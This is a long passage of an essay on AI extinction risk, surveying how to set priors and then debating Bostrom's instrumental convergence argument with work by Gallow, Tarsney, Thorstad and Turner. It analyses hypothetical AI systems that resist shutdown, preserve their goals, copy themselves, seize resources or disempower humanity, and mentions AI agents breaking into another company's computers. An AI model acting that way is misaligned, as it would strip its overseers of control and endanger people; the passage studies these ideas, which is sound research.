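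Alexander asks readers to suppose that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody knows what it will do when it arrives, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring. He then suggests that Cowen may have had a better argument in mind, perhaps that things rarely wipe out humanity, that extinction is only one of very many possibilities, or that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander answers the last of these with an example from early in the coronavirus pandemic. Doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, but nobody had done the study, so there was no evidence that it didn't either.

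A defender of Cowen could say that he only called every future anyone can imagine a "distant possibility" and never claimed AI would be fine. Alexander complains that this phrase could mean 1% or 33%, and 33% was Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Those two figures would justify very different precautions, so anyone who uses the phrase to recommend going ahead should say roughly which one they mean.

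The starship is a good answer to an argument from pure ignorance, but people know more about AI than they would about the ship. They design AI systems, choose the training, run tests and can decide not to build the next one. These facts may justify thinking disaster is less likely with AI than with the ship. But someone who relies on them is no longer arguing from ignorance, and other people can check whether the tests are any good. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, who put the risk from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000, used a similar example to support working on safety. He said that if people could roughly choose the aliens' goals before they arrived, it would obviously be worth putting a lot of time and energy into it.

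### Counting the possibilities

The principle of indifference is the rule that people should give every possibility the same credence when nothing favours one over another. It seems to offer a way to get a probability from ignorance. It works well for an ordinary die, which has six faces of the same shape, so each face gets 1/6.

If people give equal probability to every outcome they list, their estimate of the chance that AI kills us depends on how they write the list, even when they all know the same things. A person who lists "it kills us" and "it does not" gets 1/2. A person who lists a friendly, a hostile and an indifferent machine gets 1/3 by counting only the hostile one as deadly. An indifferent machine might also kill people, as builders kill ants, and counting that outcome raises the figure to 2/3. A third person who lists a hundred scenarios, in one of which everybody dies, gets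 1/100.

Alexander makes fun of the longest list by applying it to the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or long dead. They might want to buy uranium, or to settle on Venus because they like the heat. Anyone who can think of enough peaceful scenarios can push the chance of death below 0.5%, although nothing about the ship has changed. A gloomier person could raise it by listing fifty weapons the aliens might use. Alexander objects that the items on such a list are not equally specific or equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread every 555 years.

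*On Having No Clue* explains why choosing a sensible list can't repair the principle. A list is sensible for this purpose only if its items are equally likely to begin with, which is what the principle was supposed to establish.

The same problem arises with quantities. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a box factory. In a common version, the boxes are cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nobody knows anything else about them. If every length is equally likely, half of the boxes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do, because a cube with 50-centimetre sides has an eighth of the volume of the largest one.

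We can treat the speed of AI progress in the same two ways. Suppose someone knows only that some ability of AI systems doubles every 2 to 10 months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that the ability doubles in under 6 months is 50%. But the same range equals 1.2 to 6 doublings a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of more than two doublings a year, which means the same thing, is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 1.2), or 83%.

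### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Alexander ends his reply to Cowen by saying that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic" (both words are invented), should give it a 50% probability. This looks like the principle of indifference again. He seems to accept dividing the future into two possibilities, even though he rejects Cowen's division of it into a hundred.

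He addresses this in a later Astral Codex Ten post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. The 50% is for someone with no knowledge, and nobody is in that position with AI. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time, so the prior should be low. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so they can't get the prior just by counting technologies. By then, he put the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%.

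So the two positions are compatible about AI, because Alexander gets neither 50% nor 1% from ignorance alone. The 50% rule is harder to defend. Suppose someone who knows nothing gives 50% to "AI will kill everyone", 50% to "AI will serve everyone" and 50% to "AI will leave Earth and ignore everyone". At most one of these can happen, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 150%.

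The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024) describes another problem. If each of 100 bloxors independently has a 50% chance of being greeblic, the chance that at least 70 of them are is only about 0.004%, which is a very confident estimate for someone who knows nothing about bloxors. One participant suggested treating the share of greeblic bloxors as unknown. If every number of greeblic bloxors from 0 to 100 is equally likely, any single bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic, but the chance of at least 70 rises to 31 in 101, or about 31%. But this answer depends on an assumption about how much bloxors resemble one another, and a person with no knowledge of bloxors would have no basis for it.

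According to the thread, Alexander had replied, in a post for paying subscribers, that people should be neutral only about elementary statements, not those built from several others. A participant asked how anyone could tell which statements were elementary without understanding the words. The objection seems right, but Alexander doesn't need the 50% rule to answer Cowen, because the starship example is enough.

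### Choosing the past cases

Most people who want a prior look for similar cases in the past. These cases form the reference class, and the share that ended badly is the base rate. Alexander shows how easily this method can produce opposite answers. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But one human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and he says the new species wiped out the old each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call arguing back and forth with competing reference classes "reference class tennis".

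Even someone who accepts one of these classes shouldn't go all the way to 0% or 100%. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time, when it has happened s times in n cases:

chance next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows if every possible rate was equally likely before anyone looked, the same assumption that helped with the bloxors. For the inventions, it gives 1 in 102, or just under 1%. For the species, it gives 13 in 14, or about 93%. If a woman is 90% sure that the inventions are the right guide to AI and gives the other 10% to the species, her overall credence in disaster is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.93, or about 10%. If she is 99% sure of the inventions, it is about 2%, so nearly all of the disagreement is now about which class to trust.

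In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a reference class is a good guide to the extent that the process that produced the past cases resembles the one that will produce the new case. An insurer can learn about a driver from other drivers in the same city because they use the same roads and make the same kinds of mistake. The choice of class is less clear in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock notes that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

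AI resembles past inventions in that companies design it, sell it and try to fix it after accidents. But unlike a printing press, AI can have goals, at least in the thin sense in which a thermostat has one, and in 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers. Species such as *Homo erectus* resemble AI more closely in this respect because they were capable agents, but nobody designed them, tested them or had the power to switch them off.

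The record of the species is also less clear-cut than twelve out of twelve. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in East Africa at the same time for several hundred thousand years. Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and scientists still disagree about why they disappeared. Where one species gradually evolved into another, the older one vanished without anyone wiping it out. Someone who considers all this will probably give AI a higher prior than an ordinary invention and a much lower one than Alexander's species would suggest, but both 1% and 30% fall within that range.

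### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor see a disagreement this wide as a reason for governments not to use such estimates. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would believe them without seeing the evidence. They argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have no better support.

Forecasters have looked at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but some argue that we can't predict from these cases whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

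A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. We have no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that a machine as able as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much less well supported than the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

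That leaves personal judgement, and careful people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record is little help in judging their forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. Someone would need to score about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster come out ahead. A forecaster could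 therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold without being detected.

This argument is strongest against very small probability estimates. By the same formula, exposing a forecaster who never went below 10% would take only about ten thousand forecasts under the first rule. That is still a lot, but it suggests that track records can help more in distinguishing 30% from 3% than 1% from one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting human extinction, and better scoring would not remove that doubt.

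They conclude that governments should not restrict AI based on these estimates. A democratic government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and someone's guess isn't one. They don't object to forecasts of AI's test scores or its effects on jobs, which people can check. They also accept that a probability for a one-off event can make sense in principle.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

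Officials often have to decide without good numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned NASA against launching, though they had no large statistical trials, and NASA still had to choose whether to launch that day. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing else.

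People who refuse to state a probability are still judging how likely something is. Alexander imagines a space agency whose experts say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. They would say the same about Pluto and about another galaxy, so the phrase hides differences that matter to anyone planning a mission. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers let people track who has been right about AI.

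Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers may be no clearer once they reach the people in charge. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own threshold for optimism would be about a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Several readers objected that this claim is uncertain too, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could tell. The essay promises an argument for the claim later. It also says that people who want to limit freedom have to justify their numbers and have more to prove than people who don't.

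That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it isn't a guide to what anyone should believe. A court that acquits a man for lack of proof has not found that he is probably innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to treat published estimates as weak evidence. Someone who accepts those reasons should change her own estimate less when she hears an expert's figure, whether it is 12% or 0.25%.

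### Using a range

A person who finds 1% and 20% equally defensible might prefer not to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an alternative, in which a set of credences with a lowest and a highest value represents what she believes. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Good, who imagined the ultraintelligent machine in the 1960s, as saying that most subjective probabilities belong only to "some interval of values." *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a single figure would sometimes be too arbitrary.

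When new evidence arrives, she updates every credence in the set. Suppose her range is 1% to 20% and she gets evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 3. The low end rises to about 3% and the high end to about 43%. A precaution is then worth taking if its downside is 1% of the harm it would prevent, and not worth taking if its downside is 60% of that harm, whichever credence in the new range she uses. If the downside is between about 3% and 43% of the harm, the range doesn't settle what to do.

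A range can also show how little someone knows, which a single number may not. Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to do this, since 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin that someone suspects is biased in an unknown direction. A participant in the thread on The Motte explained why the difference can matter. Suppose one man has seen a coin land once, on heads, and another has seen it land 37 times, with 25 heads. By Laplace's rule, both give heads a 67% chance next time. If the coin then lands on tails, the first man's estimate drops to 50% and the second's only to 65%. The 67% is all they need if they have to bet straight away, but if they can see another toss first, the first man has much more to gain by waiting.

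Some people prefer to describe a spread of possible risks. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by factors of a hundred or more. Suppose a woman thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Her credence in a catastrophe is the average, 5.05%, and she should use that figure if she has to act now. But because the two possibilities are so far apart, finding out which is right could change her credence a great deal.

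A person who represents total ignorance with the widest possible range of credences, from just above 0% to just below 100%, can hardly learn anything. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a credence of one in a million to about one in a thousand, but one in a trillion only to about one in a billion. Her range includes arbitrarily small credences, so its low end stays near zero whatever she finds out. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats it as a serious difficulty for people who want their ranges to reflect only the evidence, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes such people as stuck in ambivalence. Bradley argues that many kinds of range avoid it. For instance, a person can leave out the most extreme credences, but total ignorance gives her no basis for deciding which ones are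 too extreme.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

Using a range still requires a list of possible outcomes. Stefánsson and fellow philosopher Katie Steele ask in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) how people should reason when they expect to think of new outcomes later.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that a new possibility should take probability from all the old ones in proportion. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will do what its makers want, a 30% chance that it will go wrong and people will correct it, and a 10% chance that it will go wrong and people will fail to correct it. He then reads about an outcome he had never considered, in which every machine obeys its owner but people hand over so many decisions that nobody is in charge any more. If he gives this a 20% chance, the others shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, so the first is still twice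 as likely as the second.

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also change how the old ones compare. In one example, a person sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. Because a party would explain the visit, the visit is no longer strong evidence of an affair, and an affair becomes less likely compared with another explanation he had already considered, that the two are just good friends. Someone who takes a machine's obedience as a sign that it shares her goals could similarly have to reconsider if she thinks of another reason for it to obey.

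People who expect surprises they can't describe can assign some probability to "something we haven't thought of", based on how often similar situations have surprised them. Ord did much the same when he gave 3.3% to unforeseen man-made dangers.

Not knowing what will happen doesn't by itself favour fear or calm, because surprises can be good. Cowen's examples are meant to show that the unforeseen effects of technology have mostly been welcome. They are some evidence about AI, but weaker evidence about a surprise that might leave nobody alive, because people survived the earlier technologies and could fix the early harms and enjoy the later benefits.

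### Why very small risks are hard to establish

Someone might still hope to show that the danger from AI is too small to think about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is difficult for any catastrophe. Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake, and the report can't include the chance of a mistake that nobody has noticed. The full probability has two parts:

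P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

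A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Whole theories can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, rather than about 4.5 billion, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.

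A safety argument for an earlier particle collider, at Brookhaven in New York, had a flaw of this kind. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, although extinction would have left nobody to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was still below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so the chance of disaster if the argument fails is usually well below 100%.

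*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well give that number, but nobody can be that sure they did the physics correctly. Having several independent arguments for safety helps, because all of them would have to be wrong for the collider to be dangerous. The collider's defenders had three, the last of which relied partly on white dwarfs.

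Critics say that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for dropping a pencil to cause a disaster, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two tiny risks cancel out. They also apply the reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

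Both uncertain numbers are larger for AI. Suppose a man has an argument that the chance of extinction is one in a billion. The argument depends on claims about future engineering rather than tested physics, so he might allow a 1 in 10 chance that it is flawed. If his credence without the argument would be 1%, the total is about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. He can still think extinction very unlikely, but he can't reasonably keep his estimate at one in a billion. Similarly, if he thinks there is a 10% chance that he will later have good reason to put the risk at 5%, his credence now must be at least 0.5%.

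The correction hardly affects moderate estimates. A small chance of a flaw might turn 10% into 10.001%. But it lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose a woman has an argument for doom with ten steps, each 95% likely to be right given the ones before it, and that doom is certain if all ten are right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If she would otherwise put the chance of doom at 5%, her total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 62%. To reach 99%, she would need other arguments that could be sound even if this one is not. Ten more arguments would add little if they also assumed that nobody can specify what humans want, because they would all fail if that assumption were wrong.

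## What can be predicted about an agent with unknown values in an unknown environment

Someone watching passengers at an airport doesn't know why most of them are travelling, but can predict that nearly all of them will hold on to their passports. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people can make similar predictions about machines much more intelligent than themselves. He made this argument in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and it remains one of the main reasons researchers give for fearing AI.

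### Bostrom's argument

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as a week in Greece. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach something else, as a passport does. In outline, Bostrom argues:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
2. So a superintelligent machine will probably not share our goals unless people take great care to give it the right ones.
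3. Almost whatever its final goal, the machine would do better if it survived, kept that goal, became more intelligent, improved its technology and gained resources, so it will probably pursue these things. (This is instrumental convergence.)
4. It will be capable enough to get them at people's expense, even if people resist.
5. So, by default, creating such a machine will end in catastrophe.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that Bostrom never states the argument carefully in full and describes most of it as speculative. The argument's boldest feature is that it predicts what a machine will probably do, even though Bostrom warns against assuming we know its goals.

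The orthogonality thesis can't support that prediction by itself, because it only concerns what is possible. To get from the first premise to the second, Bostrom also needs the claim that the process that gives the machine its goals is unlikely to result in ours without great care.

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes Bostrom's example of a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has reason to gather materials without limit and to remove anyone who might stop it. It might cooperate with people while that helped its calculations. But Bostrom says "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more digits.

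Other philosophers have used the same kind of reasoning to reach happier conclusions. As Sharadin explains, Kant argued that people have limited powers and sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls argued that people with very different ideas of a good life would all want certain "primary goods", and he used this to defend his principles of justice. A machine that never needed help would not have the reason Kant gives for helping others. The fourth premise therefore affects whether a machine would have reason to cooperate, as well as who would win a conflict.

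Sharadin objects that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He considers two that philosophers have offered, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion. The word does need explaining, because an action makes success more likely only in comparison with some alternative. Buying a fleet of lorries is a better way to get a pint of milk than lying in bed, but a worse one than walking to the shop.

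### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between a red door and a blue one. The red door leads only to outcome A, while the blue door lets the agent choose between outcomes B and C. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so suppose it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely and each value independent of the others.

The agent will choose the blue door unless A is the best of the three outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses the blue door with probability 2/3. If the blue door offered a choice of 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99%. Someone can therefore make a good prediction without knowing what the outcomes are or what the agent values.

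Now suppose the blue door jams half the time, and the agent then gets yet another random outcome, D. If the blue door is worth 0.6 to the agent on balance, there is a 60% chance that A is worth less. The overall chance that the agent chooses the blue door is therefore the door's average value. The better of two random numbers averages 2/3, and a single random number averages 1/2, so the chance is:

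1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12, or about 58%

If a jammed door leads instead to something the agent values at 0, the figure is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and the agent will usually choose the red door. The prediction has reversed because the blue door has become more dangerous, even though we know no more about how the agent values A, B or C.

The prediction also depends on whether B and C differ in any way the agent cares about. If the agent always values them equally, as most people would value two identical apples, the extra choice is worth nothing and the figure falls to 1/2.

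A real AI system deciding whether to copy itself onto other computers would face similar questions: how likely the attempt is to fail, what people will do if they catch it, and how much it could achieve by staying where it is. Someone who knows nothing about the system's goals needs at least rough answers to predict what it will do.

### What is useful and what is worth pursuing

Gallow thinks Bostrom's claim about instrumental convergence conflates what would be useful for an agent to have with what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to fetch someone's milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and build a better brain. People who say an AI "will be incentivised" to gain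 power may have shown only that power would be useful to it.

Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. But his answer doesn't address the risk of failure, which was one of his own reasons for not trying to become a billionaire. A more capable agent would fail less often, whatever it wanted.

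Gallow tests whether pursuing power would be rational by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Each complete way the world might go satisfies her desires to some degree, and there is no reason to expect one world to satisfy them better than another. Her satisfaction with a world is as likely to be a given amount above average as the same amount below it, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes the others.

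If Sia has n acts to choose from, Gallow counts an act as a convergent means when the probability that she would choose it is above 1/n. This is a low bar, since an act with an 11% chance of being chosen out of ten would pass. He points out that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are not at all likely to say either.

He proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is wiping out humanity and the other is gardening. But when she has three or more acts to choose from, or a series of decisions to make, he finds three biases.

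**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose two acts each lead to one certain outcome and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. With values like those in the door example, Sia would choose each certain act about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 29% of the time. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, which is rarely high enough to exceed the values of both certain acts. Gallow proves that this bias exists when the values follow a bell curve. He doubts that it favours the means on Bostrom's list. If Sia made herself more intelligent, she could not foresee what she would then choose, so self-improvement leaves a lot to chance. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to kill them would depend on how they fought back.

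**Preserving desires.** Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between two prizes later, or adopt new desires that would make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires is like choosing the blue door, so she would do it with probability 2/3 if her values were like those in that example. Gallow expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, but not all, and considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

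**Keeping later choices.** Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days and ends as soon as she takes one. There is a 90% chance that she would wait on the first day, because there is a 10% chance that she likes the first prize best.

Gallow shows that keeping later choices open can conflict with staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. This seems mad only because we imagine someone who wants to live, whereas Sia is as likely to value a world in which she dies as one in which she survives.

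Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. Sia may still pursue these in particular decisions, but he can't say how often because he knows "no natural way" to spread probability over all the decisions she might face. His work shows that catastrophe doesn't follow from random desires alone, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent machine would be safe. He concludes that the biases he did find give Bostrom weak support at best.

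### An objection about first steps

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader objected that he was comparing complete plans, while instrumental convergence concerns the first step. In the example of the two doors, the agent has three complete plans: take A, go through the blue door for B, or go through it for C. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, but two of the three begin with the blue door. Similarly, improving its technology could be the first step in nearly all of an agent's best plans, even if no complete plan is more likely than another to be the better one.

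Gallow replied that two biases compete here. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, which favours such steps, but these plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias is stronger. The reader then described a case meant to avoid both biases, in which an agent's early investment in technology gives it no additional actions but makes each later action change the world ten times as much.

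Whether that investment is worthwhile depends on how an agent's values for different worlds are related. Gallow assumes that Sia's are unrelated, but another reader objected that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. Suppose Sia can have a heater with settings of 19, 20 and 21 degrees, or one with settings of 10, 20 and 30. If her values are unrelated, each heater is equally likely to have the setting she likes best. If she gives similar values to similar temperatures, the first heater's settings are nearly equivalent to her, and the second heater will suit her better about two times in three. Access to a wider range of outcomes may therefore be a convergent means for agents that value similar outcomes similarly, even if it isn't for agents whose values are unrelated.

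### Tarsney's partial defence of power-seeking

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of Bostrom's claim. He also starts from ignorance of the agent's final goals, but assumes less about those goals than the door example does. He requires the probability distribution over possible goals to be symmetric, so swapping the labels on outcomes makes no difference. For example, an agent that loves A and hates B is as likely as one that loves B and hates A. The distribution must also be regular, meaning it rules out no range of possible goals. He leaves out agents that are indifferent to everything, since they hardly count as agents.

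Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and something more. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, because it loses nothing by doing so and gains under some possible goals. If the position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk to get there.

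This means Bostrom was partly right. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which has much the same effect on the world as being destroyed, so survival keeps that option and adds others. An agent can also ignore information, so gaining it without giving anything up never reduces the agent's power.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different verdicts partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes an agent can reach the same outcome from different positions. Gallow includes Sia's own choices in the outcome, so being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes, and she might prefer either. His reason is that a machine that wants to calculate pi might dislike interrupting its work to fight humanity. Tarsney agrees that an agent could dislike seeking power, and that this would make its behaviour harder to predict. But if nobody knows anything about its goals,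 it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so he suspects that power-seeking would still be more likely than not.

Few real choices add options without removing any. An AI system that seized a power station, for example, would gain electricity but lose its makers' trust. Tarsney can still rank some positions whose options don't overlap, by matching the outcomes available from one with different outcomes available from the other. The blue door, which offers a choice between B and C, gives more power in this sense than the red door, which leads to a single outcome, because the choice is worth at least as much to a random agent. But he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

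His proof uses a choice like this one, with ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it from the first position | Chance of getting it from the second position |
|---|---|---|
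| Any outcome except one | 100% | about 92% |
| One particular outcome | about 11% | 25% |

An agent will choose the first position if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please. Predicting what a random agent will do therefore requires knowing how many agents are easy to please, which is a fact about their goals.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

The difficulty disappears with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, could be in a better position. Nobody is likely to have that much power, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive.

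Suppose the blue door offers a choice of 99 outcomes but jams half the time, leaving the agent with a random one. The agent will still choose the blue door just under 75% of the time. But an agent with good prospects may refuse to gamble, even for near-absolute power. If the red door leads to something the agent already values at 0.9, it will risk the blue door only about 19% of the time.

Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of such power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power can rule out a quiet life. In Bostrom's argument, great capability would therefore make a machine more likely to seek power, as well as dangerous if it did. Someone who expects many AI systems to keep one another in check can reject more of the argument than someone who expects a single system to outclass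 everyone else.

An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, without any conflict. Agents fight over power when they want different things and refuse to give way, and Tarsney has not yet worked out how often that would lead a random agent to disempower others.

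Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, suggest that the argument becomes stronger with more assumptions about the AI's environment. For example, its makers might routinely destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, or frustrate most of their goals, which would give such systems more reason to resist. Cappelen and colleagues propose estimating how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. With illustrative figures of 50%, 20% and 30%, the risk from this route would be 3%. People have some control over the second figure because it depends on how they treat AI.

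### How much power an agent would want

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a proof that AI systems would pursue power would fall well short of Bostrom's conclusion, which requires that they would be likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad wants his salary, and money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people also find ruling the world rather unappealing.

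A defender of Bostrom can reply that Thorstad has values that intelligence does not guarantee. The machine that calculates pi doesn't care about people, so it has no concern for them that could outweigh its reason to get more computers. But this reply assumes that the machine has no goal that protects people. A machine that cared mostly about pi and somewhat about people might stop well short of catastrophe.

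Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among states, avoiding shutdown is better for the agent than accepting it. In their model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while avoiding it usually leaves several other states within reach. If there are three other states and all four are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will avoid shutdown 75% of the time.

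Thorstad responds with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Instead of shutting the agent down, its makers offer it a large network of harmless states, where it can do things like count sheep for ever but can't leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still only three others, the same reasoning predicts that the agent will go to Dreamland 97% of the time. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are all much the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict what the agent would do about shutdown.

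Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the view that the agent would see through the trick. Turner's defenders might share it and argue that real power matters because it lets an agent change things it cares about. That seems right, but it assumes that the agent cares about the world outside Dreamland, so the prediction is no longer made in ignorance of the agent's goals.

### Whether goals are random

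An AI system's goals aren't drawn at random, because developers choose its training and test the results. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that the theorems assume too little about designers to predict what will happen when designers use their judgement. Treating all goals as equally likely applies the principle of indifference again, and Dreamland shows that it has the same problem here. One reader of Gallow's draft went further and said that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to use the frequencies that actual training would produce.

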